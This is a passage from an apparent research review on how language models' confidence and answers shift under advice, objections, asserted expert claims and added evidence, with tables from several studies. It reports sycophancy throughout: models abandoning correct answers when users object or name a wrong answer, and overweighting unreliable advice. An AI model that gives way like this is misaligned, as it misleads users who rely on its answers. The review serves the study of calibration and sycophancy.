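Averaged over the three kinds of advice, the model changed 32.5% of its answers when it could not see its first answer and 13.1% when it could. After opposing advice, it changed 85.0% of answers with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. All the changes with the first answer visible followed opposing advice. With it hidden, the averages imply that the model also changed roughly 12% of answers after neutral advice.

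Seeing its own earlier answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21, after adjustment for the advice. The model had produced the answer from the same question, so seeing it added no new evidence and would not have changed an ideal reasoner's confidence. People also tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, and Kumaran and colleagues use the same name for the effect in language models.

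The model might simply have copied the letter it saw. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues used a task the model always got right, picking the even number out of two, and in some runs replaced its visible answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of the wrong answers and 8.8% of its own, whereas a model that only copied would have kept both equally often. So the model processes the question again. The control is less conclusive for questions about latitudes, because the model often doesn't know the answer and has less reason to reject the displayed letter.

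Another possible explanation for the bias is that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the network's weights. Kumaran and colleagues invented cities and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so the model needed no stored knowledge. The bias persisted. The model changed 33.2% of its answers when its first answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible.

Attributing the first answer to another model of similar size and unknown accuracy did remove the bias. The answering model then changed 31.3% of answers when the first answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, a difference well within chance. But the model should give more weight to another model's answer, which is at least weak evidence, than to its own answer repeated back to it, which is no evidence.

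Stated confidence is also higher when an answer is presented as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed identical answers in either the assistant's message or the user's and asked six open models how confident they were. On average, P(True) was 0.158 higher for answers in the assistant's message, stated percentages were 0.181 higher, and ratings on a scale from "very low" to "very high" were 0.268 higher. The test covered all four options of every question, including those the model would not have chosen, so placing an answer in the assistant's message was enough to raise confidence. For stated percentages, the effect ranged from 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.354 for Qwen3 30B.

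The result from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues affects how to measure revisions, although they did not study revisions themselves. If a model rates an answer in the assistant's message before a challenge, then rates the same answer quoted by the user afterward, its confidence may appear to fall only because the user is quoting the answer.

### How far the advice should have moved the model

Suppose the model's confidence in its original answer, B, is $p$, and an adviser of accuracy $a$ recommends A. If B is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which has probability $1-a$. If A is right, the adviser is correct, which has probability $a$. Bayes' rule then gives

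$$P(B \mid \text{advice } A)=\frac{(1-a)\,p}{(1-a)\,p+a\,(1-p)}$$

With a prior of 0.80 and an adviser who is right 70% of the time, this is

$$\frac{0.30\times 0.80}{0.30\times 0.80+0.70\times 0.20}=\frac{0.24}{0.38}\approx 0.63$$

Under Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall by 0.17 and it should keep its answer. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice. At that ratio, confidence in B would fall by 0.43 to 0.37, and the model would switch to A. A fall that large would be correct if the adviser were 87% accurate, but the adviser here is 70% accurate.

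Supporting advice had almost the right effect, with a ratio of 1.095. If the same adviser had recommended B, confidence should have risen from 0.80 to 0.90, and at this ratio it would have risen to 0.91. These examples are illustrative because the actual ratio varied with the starting confidence and the adviser's accuracy.

Confidence can fall more after opposing advice than it rises after supporting advice without any bias. In the example, the correct changes are a fall of 0.17 and a rise of 0.10, because confidence that starts at 0.80 has more room to fall. Kumaran and colleagues also compare the two kinds of advice directly, without the Bayesian standard, but this comparison is weaker evidence of bias than the ratios.

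The ratios can exaggerate a modest overreaction when the model starts out very confident, because Bayes' rule then often requires only a tiny change. Opposing advice from an adviser with 60% accuracy should lower a confidence of 0.99 by about 0.005, so a drop of 0.05 gives a ratio of about 10. At 50% accuracy, the correct change is zero and the ratio is undefined. The difference between the model's final confidence and the Bayesian figure avoids both problems, and it is also large. After opposing advice with the first answer hidden, confidence in that answer was on average 0.30 lower than Bayes' rule requires.

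The changed answers point the same way. Under Bayes' rule, the model should switch only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own initial confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found the level of initial confidence at which Gemma switched half the time, again with its first answer hidden:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | A Bayesian switches if initial confidence is below | Gemma switched half the time at |
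|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 (so never) | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the advice was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, yet it overturned about half of the answers the model had given with a confidence of 0.77. A badly chosen temperature for the second turn can't explain this, because no temperature changes which of two options is more likely.

The calculation also assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. Two models trained on the same dataset would probably share some mistakes, in which case the model overreacted by more than the formula suggests and should have lowered its confidence even less. Take 100 questions on which the model's confidence is 0.80 and the adviser is right 70 times. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 6 questions. They disagree on 38, and the model is right on 24 of those, or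 63%. If both are wrong on 12 questions, they disagree on 26, and the model is right on 18 of those, or 69%.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, that token probabilities depart from Bayes' rule when models receive real evidence instead of advice. They gave seven models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the rest. The models' updated estimates typically differed from those Bayes' rule required by 0.24 to 0.50, depending on the model. For every model except GPT-4o, the updated estimates also predicted the diagnosis less well than the initial ones, despite using more information.

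However, their Bayesian standard is less reliable than the one for advice, because it depends on the model's own estimates of how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and those estimates may be poor. In the latitude experiment, the prompt gives the adviser's accuracy.

### Two biases that can cancel out

In an ordinary chat the model's earlier answer stays visible, so both biases act at once. Kumaran and colleagues estimated the overweighting of opposing advice in this situation by first subtracting the average boost from seeing the answer. They got a ratio of 2.0. In the worked example, the advice would then lower confidence by 0.34 and the visible answer would raise it by 0.21, for a final value of 0.67. That is close to the correct 0.63, but only because two errors offset each other. (The subtraction assumes that the boost is equally large whether or not the adviser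 objects, which nobody has tested.)

The same thing happened in the real data. The table gives the average of a model's final confidence in its original answer minus the Bayesian figure, so positive numbers mean too much confidence.

| Model | Neutral advice, answer hidden | Neutral advice, answer visible | Opposing advice, answer hidden | Opposing advice, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.00 | +0.21 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
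| Gemma 3 27B | −0.08 | +0.14 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | +0.14 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

When Gemma 3 27B could see its own answer, its average response to opposing advice was almost exactly the correct size. When its answer was hidden, the response was 3.40 times the correct size, the largest of the three. A change in token probability of the right size in one condition therefore does not show that the model weighed the evidence properly.

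GPT-4o, by contrast, changed 83.8% of its visible answers after opposing advice, and its confidence ended far too low even when it could see them. But its confidence also fell by 0.15 in the baseline, where it received no new information. Up to half of its shortfall with the answer hidden may therefore come from the second prompt rather than the advice. A re-ask control addresses the same problem for stated confidence.

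OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, changed 42.6% of hidden answers and 18.1% of visible ones. Its token probabilities were not available, so we can't tell whether its confidence moved the same way. A small DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters didn't follow the advice. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%).

Gemma 3 12B also shows this pattern on questions that are not about latitude. Kumaran and colleagues used a regression to predict the model's final confidence on four-option trivia questions from its initial confidence, the advice and whether its first answer was visible. The regression predicted best when opposing and supporting advice had separate weights, and it then also closely fitted results on school maths problems. The journal version of the study (Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and others, *Nature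 Machine Intelligence*, 2026) reaches the same two conclusions about choice-supportive bias and opposing advice.

### What this means for reported changes

Kumaran and colleagues did not ask any model to state its confidence, so their experiment cannot show whether a stated change matches an internal one. It does show that the revision itself biases the internal measure. If the stated confidence of the model in the worked example had fallen from 80% to 63% while its token probability fell from 0.80 to 0.37, a researcher who took the token probability as the truth would conclude that the stated confidence had fallen too little, although 63% is the figure that fits the evidence. If the stated confidence had instead fallen to 37%, it would have matched the token probability, but both would have been too low.

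*Geometric Parrots* (2026) measured stated confidence in models that take images as well as text. Repeated assertions could make a model abandon a correct answer, but its stated confidence hardly changed. No model's average confidence changed by more than 0.079 in any condition. In one condition, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average went from 0.982 to 0.978, although only 918 of its 1,658 replies had a usable rating on both turns.

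The steady ratings in *Geometric Parrots* need not contradict the large falls in token probability. The ratings are for whichever answer the model currently gives, whereas Kumaran and colleagues tracked the original answer. A model's rating can therefore stay steady even when its confidence in its first answer falls sharply.

### Whether initial confidence predicts a change of answer

Gemma gave up its low-confidence answers more readily than its high-confidence ones, as it should if token probability measures something like certainty. Across all conditions, initial confidence and the experimental factors together accounted for 96% of the variation in how often it changed its answer. This fit is so close that it must describe averages over groups of questions rather than single answers. After neutral advice with the answer hidden, the model changed its answer steadily less often as confidence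 rose. After opposing advice, it switched almost every time below a certain level of confidence and rarely above it.

This is a correlation, so a third factor, such as the difficulty of the question, could cause both. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by an overlapping group of researchers, examines causation for a different decision, whether to answer or abstain.

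Pal and colleagues appear to disagree. In a later version of their paper, titled *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, they stress that models sometimes keep low-confidence answers and abandon high-confidence ones. They asked the same seven models questions about code, facts, graduate-level science and school maths, then objected to the answers with phrases such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect".

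They measured initial confidence in two ways. One was a version of P(True), which they measured in a separate turn after the model had answered. The other, which they used only for the three open models, was the share of 100 sampled answers that agreed with the original. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model kept its answers in that group. A correlation of +1 means the model kept its answers more often with each step up in confidence, and −1 means it kept them less often with each step.

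Of the 40 scores, one for each combination of model, dataset and measure, only four were negative, and all four used P(True). Averaged over the four datasets, the P(True) scores ranged from 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, and the sampling scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.68. GPT-4o, the only model in both studies, scored 0.84 with P(True). Kumaran and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o changed its less confident answers more often.

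The worst result was Llama's score of −0.89 with P(True) on factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset, which means it was more likely to abandon an answer the more confident it was. With sampling, it scored +0.64 on the same questions. The model and the objections were also the same, so the difference comes from the measure of confidence.

Sampling is also closer than P(True) to the option probabilities in the latitude experiment, and the two studies agree when compared on these measures. When an answer is a single letter, the share of samples that give that letter approaches its raw token probability as the number of samples grows. P(True) measures a second judgement, which the model makes after it has answered. Since models rate answers in their own messages too highly, P(True) may be a poor guide to how firmly they will hold to those answers.

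Rank correlation can also make a small effect look large. A model that kept 50% of its least confident answers and 51% of its most confident ones would score +1, as long as the rate rose with each step up in confidence. Llama kept only about 18% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones on SimpleQA, so its score of −0.89 reflects differences within a narrow range. These differences are probably not noise, because the score was about −0.8 among right answers and wrong answers separately. But they explain little of Llama's behavior, since it abandoned nearly all its answers when someone objected.

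The objections also differ. The adviser in the latitude experiment recommends a specific alternative and has a stated accuracy, whereas Pal and colleagues only told the model that it was wrong. This difference matters. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for moral verdicts on 240 short scenarios, then either asserted the opposite verdict or just disputed the answer. How easily a model changed its answer under one kind of objection was almost unrelated to how easily it did so under the other (average rank correlation −0.01).

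The models gave way to both kinds of objection far more often when they had been uncertain. Huang and Zhang measured certainty by asking for each verdict 21 times before any objection. To isolate the effect of the objection, they replayed the conversation without it and subtracted the changes that still occurred. The effect was larger on scenarios where the model's own verdicts were divided than on those where all 21 agreed, by about 40 percentage points for a fairly confident opposing opinion and about 37 points for a mild dispute. One of the ten models in this analysis, Anthropic's Opus 5, did not give way at any level of certainty.

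Even so, about half of the total effect in the three models most easily swayed by an opinion came from scenarios on which all 21 verdicts had agreed. Sonnet 5, also from Anthropic, gave way on 92% of the ten scenarios where it was most divided, but also on 17.5% of those where it had been consistent. There were so many consistent scenarios that even a low rate produced many changes. Initial confidence can therefore predict well which answers a model will abandon, even though the model had seemed sure of many of the answers it abandons.

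## Calibration from turn to turn under persuasion and added evidence

Kumaran and colleagues could calculate how much a model's confidence should change because they invented the adviser and set its accuracy. In an ordinary conversation, the user's accuracy is unknown, so researchers can only check whether the model's confidence at each turn matches how often its answers at that turn are right. Zhang and colleagues did this in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, where the user keeps trying to talk the model out of its answer.

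### Calibration at a single turn

Their measure, ECE@T, is the ordinary ECE of the answers from turn $T$ alone. Pooling the turns can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 in each of 100 first answers, of which 80 are right, and in each of 100 second answers, of which 60 are right. Together, 140 of the 200 are right and the ECE is zero, although each turn has an ECE of 0.1. Pooling also hid most of the second-turn error in the real data. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the ECE of sequence likelihood was 0.064 at turn one and 0.264 at turn two, but only 0.094 over all turns together.

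Each conversation began with a question from TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) or Natural Questions (real search queries). The model had to answer in a few words, and GPT-3.5-turbo judged whether the answer was right. The user then sent one of eight messages at random, ranging from "Are you certain about that?" to "That is a stupid response! Think before you answer." Only one of the eight proposed a different answer, and none gave any evidence. The messages continued until the model changed its answer, for up to five turns.

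This stopping rule doesn't affect which questions reach turn two, because every conversation gets a first challenge. From turn three on, only the questions where the model kept its answer remain, and those answers are more often right. Suppose 60% of a model's first answers are right, and the model keeps 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones after each challenge. Then 71% of the answers it keeps after one challenge are right, and 79% of those it keeps after two. So a change in ECE between turns two and four partly reflects a change in which questions remain. The rule also ends the conversation when the model revises its answer, so researchers can't observe whether it would defend the new answer or go back to the old one.

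### Errors after the first challenge

On TriviaQA, all three measures became less well calibrated between the first turn and the second, in all three models:

| ECE, turn one → turn two | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.064 → 0.264 | 0.241 → 0.334 | 0.102 → 0.155 |
| Stated confidence | 0.220 → 0.417 | 0.436 → 0.582 | 0.264 → 0.309 |
| P(True) | 0.229 → 0.325 | 0.314 → 0.383 | 0.257 → 0.274 |

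For Llama, the ECE of both sequence likelihood and stated confidence rose by 0.20. ECE depends on accuracy as well as confidence. If a model abandons many right answers when challenged, its accuracy falls, and the ECE of any overconfident measure rises even if the measure itself doesn't change. The table therefore shows that neither measure fell enough to match the lower accuracy, but not that the two moved together or followed the same internal change.

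In an extreme case from Harshavardhan's small experiment, the ECE of GPT-5.2's stated confidence rose from 0.355 to 0.629 over five turns of mild follow-ups on 15 questions. The stated confidence barely changed, so nearly all of the increase must have come from changes in which answers counted as correct.

The direction of the change also varies. Tran found that persuasion lowered the ECE of stated confidence in Qwen2.5 7B on the same dataset.

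Zhang and colleagues also looked at individual conversations with Llama. Among those in which sequence likelihood rose after the challenge, an average of 23.7% across the three datasets had gone from a right answer to a wrong one. This is enough to rule out simply trusting whichever answer has the higher likelihood. A rise might still be a better sign than a fall, but judging that would require the same percentage for conversations in which likelihood fell.

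### The same answers without the conversation

A second comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows that much of the error comes from including the rest of the conversation when computing an answer's likelihood. When they computed the likelihood of each turn's answer given only the original question, Llama's second-turn ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.264 to 0.081, and it stayed between 0.070 and 0.094 through turn five. Qwen's second-turn ECE fell from 0.334 to 0.247, and Gemma's fell from 0.155 to 0.103.

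Removing the history can't change whether an answer is correct, so the difference must come from the likelihoods. The two sets of figures differ even at turn one, where there is no history to remove (0.064 against 0.076 for Llama), so some other detail of the runs must have differed, but that gap is small compared with the one at turn two. Llama was overconfident after the challenge, which suggests that the history had made the likelihood of its second answers too high.

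One likely cause is repetition. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) describes a case in which repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" in the next repetition from 0.03 to almost 1. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) confirmed that token probabilities climb as a model repeats text in a loop. If a model keeps its answer after a challenge, its earlier reply is already in the conversation, and repetition alone will raise the probability of the second copy. The same applies when the user names an answer and the model adopts it.

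Elimination might explain why the probability rises when a model switches to an answer nobody has mentioned, which repetition doesn't explain. Suppose a model gives its first answer a probability of 0.60, its second choice 0.25 and everything else 0.15. The user says the first answer is wrong, and the model drops it. If the remaining probabilities keep their proportions, the second choice now has 0.25/0.40, or 0.63. The probability of the current answer has risen slightly, from 0.60 to 0.63, but unless the user knew something, the second choice is still right only a quarter of the time. Nobody has tested how much of the inflation comes from each of these causes.

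The likelihood after the question alone is the probability the model gives its second answer without seeing the user's follow-up, so this result doesn't make it a better measure of what the model currently thinks. Leaving out the follow-up works well when it contains no evidence, as in this experiment. If the user had pasted in a document that proved the new answer, the score would not have reflected it.

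### A wrong answer asserted by an expert

Multiple-choice questions let researchers track a single wrong option. Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, asked 22 models 1,302 such questions, once plainly and once with a false claim from a supposed expert, such as a physician confident that option B is correct. The two versions were separate prompts, so the models weren't revising an earlier reply.

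With the claim in the prompt, GPT-4's probability for the asserted wrong option was 0.69 higher, and its probability for the correct option was 0.51 lower. It chose the asserted option on 80% of questions, including the roughly 10% of questions on which it had already chosen that option without the claim. GPT-4.1's probabilities for the same options were only 0.02 higher and 0.01 lower. The prompt named the wrong option for both models, so repetition alone can't explain GPT-4's shift.

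GPT-4's response resembles the overweighting of advice that Kumaran and colleagues measured, but the expert's accuracy was not stated, so we can't calculate exactly how large the response should have been. Celebi and colleagues did not ask models to state their confidence, and their results include no usable token probabilities for several of the most resistant models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, the contrast between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 is a reason not to assume that larger or newer models would behave like the three small ones in the persuasion experiment.

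### A calibrator trained on activations

Zhang and colleagues then tried to correct the second-turn error with MTCal, a two-layer probe on the average of the language model's last-layer activations. They left the language model unchanged and trained only the probe. To do this, they sorted the answers at each turn into bins by sequence likelihood and used each bin's accuracy as the target for every answer in it.

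MTCal's expected calibration error (ECE) on the second turn was between 0.02 and 0.09 for every combination of model and dataset. For Llama on TriviaQA, it was 0.023. DCal, a version trained to be calibrated over all turns pooled together, had an ECE of 0.213 there, so most of the improvement came from using separate targets for each turn.

This could mean that the model internally represents its revised answer as probably wrong, but the calibrator may only be detecting that a user has objected. After a challenge, the activations almost certainly carry some trace of the objection. A calibrator that detected this trace and output the average accuracy at that turn would have an ECE of zero without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

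AUROC would help decide between these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it. They report the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better, and it reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA with Llama, MTCal's Brier score was 0.200 against 0.222 for sequence likelihood, a modest improvement compared with the drop in ECE. On SciQ with Gemma, stated confidence scored 0.107 against MTCal's 0.122 despite much worse calibration, which implies that it separated right answers from wrong ones better than MTCal did.

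MTCal also worked on SciQ and Natural Questions after training on TriviaQA alone, which the paper takes as a sign that it captures the model's confidence in facts. Since accuracy differs between datasets, MTCal probably learned something about how hard a question is for the model. But the user's messages were the same in all three datasets, so anything MTCal learned about how those messages affect the model's answers would also have carried over.

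In one of the paper's example conversations, the model names Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster. MTCal's confidence rises from 0.65 to 0.69 to 0.75 as the model repeats this answer under challenge, then falls to 0.44 when the model switches to Henry of Grosmont. An outside observer should adjust their confidence in the same way, because answers the model keeps when challenged are more often right. But the model itself may not have become any surer of Henry IV. MTCal predicts correctness from the model's activations, and accurate predictions don't show that the model holds that degree of confidence.

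### Confidence as clues accumulate

By contrast, confidence should usually rise when users add helpful information. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang and colleagues (a different group) gave models true clues one at a time. The clues are yes-or-no facts about a hidden object in the 20Q dataset and descriptions of a city in GUESS. The GRACE and TRICKME datasets contain quiz questions whose clues grow more specific. The conversations were fixed in advance, and the models only had to guess the answer after each clue.

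Conversations differ in length, so they measured progress as the fraction of the conversation completed and sorted the answers into $B$ bins by that fraction. InfoECE is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over these bins:

$$\mathrm{InfoECE}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

InfoECE is a weaker test than ordinary ECE because overconfidence and underconfidence at the same stage can cancel out. If a model is 90% confident in half of its answers at some stage and 10% confident in the other half, and half of the answers in each group are right, InfoECE is zero, while ordinary ECE is 0.4.

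They used Kendall's τ to measure whether confidence rises over a conversation. τ is the number of pairs of turns in which the later confidence is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, confidences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6 make six pairs, of which five rise and one falls, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

They also introduced P(Sufficient), which works like P(True) but is the model's probability that the clues so far are enough to establish that a given answer is the correct one. If the only clues are that a city is inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia, the guess "Bogor" may well be right, but the clues don't establish it.

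The largest differences appeared with Llama 3.1 70B on GUESS:

| Measure | InfoECE | τ for the current answer | τ for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.569 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.800 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| P(Sufficient) | 0.053 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

GUESS suits P(Sufficient) unusually well, which helps explain its excellent result here. The model was right on only 19% of turns, so a measure that stays low until the clues are nearly complete will be close to accuracy for most of the conversation. On 20Q, P(Sufficient) was worse calibrated than P(True) for Qwen2.5 72B, with an InfoECE of 0.459 against 0.421. InfoECE is also an odd way to judge P(Sufficient), because a lucky early guess counts as correct even though the clues don't yet support it.

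The last two columns differ because a good clue can justifiably lower confidence in the current answer. It may rule out a confident guess and leave the model with a less certain one. There is less reason for confidence in the correct answer to fall when every clue is true. Zhang and colleagues write that confidence rose more steadily with all methods when they measured it for the correct answer. That holds for most of their results, but stated confidence in the table tended slightly downward.

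### Clues that carry no information

A confidence measure might rise just because the conversation gets longer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the latest clue with a useless exchange, such as asking whether the city has people living in it and answering yes. On GUESS, this raised P(True) for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.74 to 0.85, while the real clue raised it to 0.83. Across all models and measures in the two guessing games, useless exchanges changed confidence significantly in 18 of 40 comparisons, and real clues did so in 27.

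P(Sufficient) seldom rose after a useless exchange. For Llama 3.1 70B it fell from 0.14 to 0.03, compared with 0.28 after a real clue. This drop is an error in the cautious direction, because the earlier clues support the answer as well as they did before, but the paper counts it in the measure's favour, as a penalty for an empty turn. For Qwen2.5 72B, P(Sufficient) didn't distinguish the two cases, falling from 0.65 to 0.53 after a useless exchange and to 0.52 after a real clue.

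The other measures moved in the same direction for some models but not for others. After a real clue on GUESS, Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence rose from 0.71 to 0.84, its P(True) from 0.88 to 0.95, and agreement among its samples from 0.52 to 0.72. With Qwen2.5 7B, stated confidence fell from 0.69 to 0.60 while P(True) rose from 0.40 to 0.50. Each measure refers to the model's current answer, so the published averages don't show which of Qwen's two measures changed appropriately after the clue.

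The format of the clues also affected confidence. Replacing the back-and-forth with a short summary in a single prompt barely changed accuracy on average, but P(Sufficient) for Qwen2.5 7B on 20Q dropped from 0.63 to 0.13, and P(True) for Llama 3.1 8B on GUESS dropped from 0.81 to 0.52. Such large drops with almost the same information and accuracy suggest that neither measure directly reflects how much evidence the model has.

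### Evidence of varying reliability

Clues in these games are always true, whereas evidence in real conversations may be false, irrelevant or right by accident. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave models questions with several kinds of evidence and compared stated confidence, token probability and the share of samples that gave the most common answer. They used a fresh prompt for each kind instead of a continuing conversation. These are the averages for GPT-4o on 200 science questions, with the accuracy from the runs that asked for stated confidence:

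| Evidence in the prompt | Accuracy | Stated | Token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.730 | 0.925 | 0.621 | 0.872 |
| Correct explanation | 0.915 | 0.986 | 0.799 | 0.968 |
| Right answer reached by a lucky guess | 0.880 | 0.902 | 0.833 | 0.959 |
| Explanation for a different question | 0.700 | 0.861 | 0.565 | 0.852 |
| False explanation | 0.675 | 0.875 | 0.653 | 0.871 |

All three measures rose with a correct explanation and fell with an irrelevant one. The fall was an error, since an irrelevant passage should have changed nothing. The size of the change could also differ greatly between measures. With irrelevant evidence on trivia questions, the stated confidence of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 0.909 to 0.450, while its token probability stayed at 0.882.

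The lucky guesses are texts that mention the right answer but reach it through a vague memory or a hunch. With these, GPT-4o's stated confidence fell slightly, while its token probability rose by 0.21, more than with a proper explanation. The contrast was greater on school maths problems, where stated confidence fell from 0.924 to 0.830 and token probability rose from 0.354 to 0.540. This makes sense if token probability mostly reflects how strongly the text points to one answer, while stated confidence also reflects how good the reasoning sounds.

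The effect of false explanations is harder to interpret, because the model may change its answer. Kim and colleagues test whether evidence against a hypothesis lowers confidence in it, as Bayes' rule requires, but they measure confidence in whichever answer the model gives. When GPT-3.5-turbo received false solutions to maths problems, its token probability rose from 0.218 to 0.738 and its stated confidence from 0.740 to 0.931, while its accuracy stayed below 10%. It had probably adopted the false solutions, so these averages don't show whether its confidence fell in the answers it would otherwise have given.

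In a further test, every text contained the right answer, but the apparent strength of the evidence varied. A claim might come from a leading journal or an anonymous blog post. Gemini's stated confidence was 0.981 with the more credible source and 0.822 with the less credible one, while its token probability was 0.944 and 0.955 respectively. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o showed a similar pattern across four such contrasts, which also covered how detailed and how recent the evidence was. Stronger evidence significantly raised stated confidence (p = 0.015) and agreement among samples (p = 0.038), but not token probability (p = 0.758). The significance tests compare a few averages instead of individual answers, so the last result is only weak evidence that token probability is unaffected by the reliability of the evidence.

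It isn't obvious which measure behaved better. The source made almost no difference to Gemini's accuracy (0.865 against 0.855), since the right answer was always in the text, so a measure calibrated on these questions shouldn't depend on the source. But a sensible reader who didn't know how the texts had been written would trust the blog post less, and Gemini's stated confidence was also lower for the blog post.

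Differences between the prompts may also have caused some of the split between stated confidence and token probability. The prompt for stated confidence asked for the probability that the guess is correct "based on the given evidence", which could lead the model to judge the evidence rather than just use it. The prompt for token probability asked only for a guess.

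## Four confidence measures taken on the same conversations

Tran recorded stated confidence, sequence likelihood, a frozen probe and P(True) on the same conversations. This is the most direct test so far of whether stated confidence and an internal measure move together when a model reconsiders an answer, because most other experiments took one measure at a time or scored each one only against correctness. Each question had one fixed first turn, and only the user's second message varied.

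### What the user does and which answer the user names

A user who writes "That's wrong, it was Hopper" objects to the model's answer and supplies another one. Studies of pushback usually test the two together. Tran separated them by varying whether the user asked again, agreed or objected, and whether the user named the right answer, a plausible wrong answer or no answer.

The main results come from Qwen2.5-7B on 200 TriviaQA questions. Its first answer was right on 119 of them and wrong on 81.

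| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy afterwards | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard re-ask | 0 | 5 | 0.570 | −0.10 |
| "Again, briefly." | 4 | 12 | 0.555 | −0.01 |
| Agreement | 2 | 8 | 0.565 | −0.10 |
| Objection, no answer named | 12 | 71 | 0.300 | −0.16 |
| Right answer named, no objection | 57 | 10 | 0.830 | −0.08 |
| Objection naming the right answer | 65 | 15 | 0.845 | −0.15 |
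| Wrong answer named, no objection | 1 | 77 | 0.215 | −0.14 |
| Objection naming a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 0.445 | −0.17 |

The model's answers mostly followed the answer the user named. When the user objected and named the right answer, the model corrected 65 of its 81 errors, and when the user named the right answer without objecting, it corrected 57. When the user objected without naming an answer, the model corrected only 12 errors and lost 71 right answers. (The 15 right answers apparently lost after the user named the right answer are mostly artefacts of the scoring.) Oddly, the model lost more than twice as many right answers when the user named a wrong answer without objecting as when the user also objected.

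The pattern holds across different wordings and models. Across 27 everyday paraphrases, the model corrected itself on 27.5% of questions when the user named the right answer and on 2.6% when the user named none. In twelve combinations of model and dataset, the models corrected between 48 and 116 answers out of 200 when the user objected and named the right answer, and between 0 and 11 when the user asked the question again.

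Of Qwen's 81 errors that survived one re-ask, repeated re-asks had corrected only three by the tenth turn, and a fresh chat corrected none. Naming the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. Tran then ran two replications on four models, preregistering the design and decision rule before generating any data. Every message that didn't contain an answer corrected fewer than 15% of such errors, although one reached 15% for Llama-3-8B under a different way of labelling the answers.

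Stated confidence hardly followed any of this. It fell every time, though accuracy after the second message ranged from 0.215 to 0.845. The drop was 0.15 when an objection supplied the right answer and 0.17 when it supplied a wrong one.

Tran attributes the fall mainly to the number of turns, but the second row of the table is evidence against that. "Again, briefly." also adds a turn, yet stated confidence fell by only 0.01. The standard re-ask also told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, and that instruction may have lowered the rating. The measured effect of an objection therefore depends heavily on which re-ask is used as the control. An objection naming a wrong answer lowered stated confidence by 0.07 more than the standard re-ask did, but by 0.16 more than the short one.

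### Four readings of the same reply

The model wrote its stated confidence in a separate field, and Tran took the other three measures from its activations and token probabilities. All four measure confidence in the current answer, so when the model switches answers, the change in a measure is the difference between confidence in the old answer and confidence in the new one.

The first four rows below are Tran's average changes. The last two subtract the change after the standard re-ask, which serves as the control.

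| User's second message | Stated confidence | Sequence likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard re-ask | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agreement | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Objection naming a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Objection naming the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |
| Wrong-answer objection minus re-ask | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.265 |
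| Right-answer objection minus re-ask | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.010 |

After every message, the raw changes in the four measures differ in direction. When the model is asked again, its stated confidence falls, while its sequence likelihood and the probe's estimate rise and P(True) stays the same.

The averages make this opposition look more common than it was. Likelihood rose while stated confidence fell in only 51 of the 200 re-ask conversations. In another 121, likelihood rose and the model stated the same confidence again.

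The rise in likelihood is also weak evidence that the model became more confident, since repetition alone can produce it. Tran likewise interprets the rise as fluency in repeating an answer.

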